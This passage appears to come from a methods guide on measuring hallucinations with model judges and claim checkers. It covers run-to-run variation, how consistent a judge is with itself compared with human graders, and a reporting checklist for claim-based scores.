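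When repeating a run, the developer should compare individual labels, because changes in opposite directions can leave the score the same. In Masimov and colleagues' study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations that reviewers later confirmed, but three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run also generated new answers, so the checker wasn't the only source of variation. To test the checker alone, the developer has to keep the answers and claims fixed.

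Stable labels can still be wrong. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, one judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 3.45 points across repeated runs. Human graders' scores for a single answer spanned 23.9 points, which is a range and so isn't directly comparable. The judge was still clearly more consistent with itself than the graders were with one another, but that doesn't make it a better grader.

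### Reporting checklist

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for evaluations that use model judges. Fiedler adds that when the judge's error rates look bad, researchers should weaken their claims instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favorable result. For claim-based scores, a report should include the following, along with the formulas and settings already described:

- the raw score, the corrected score and the name of the correction;
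- the number of questions, answers and claims, and the number of answers without claims;
- how the evaluators chose the audit claims, and the weights if they oversampled any group;
- for each system, how many supported and unsupported audit claims the checker accepted and rejected;
- sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals;
- the extractor's omission rates for supported and unsupported claims, and how many claims it invented;
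- who labeled the audit claims, what information they could see, and how often two reviewers agreed;
- how many reference claims the reviewers corrected or removed;
- a 95% interval for each score, whether it comes from resampling questions or claims, and whether it includes uncertainty from the audit;
- for a comparison, the paired difference between the systems and its interval;
- the results of the quick tests, including any that failed.
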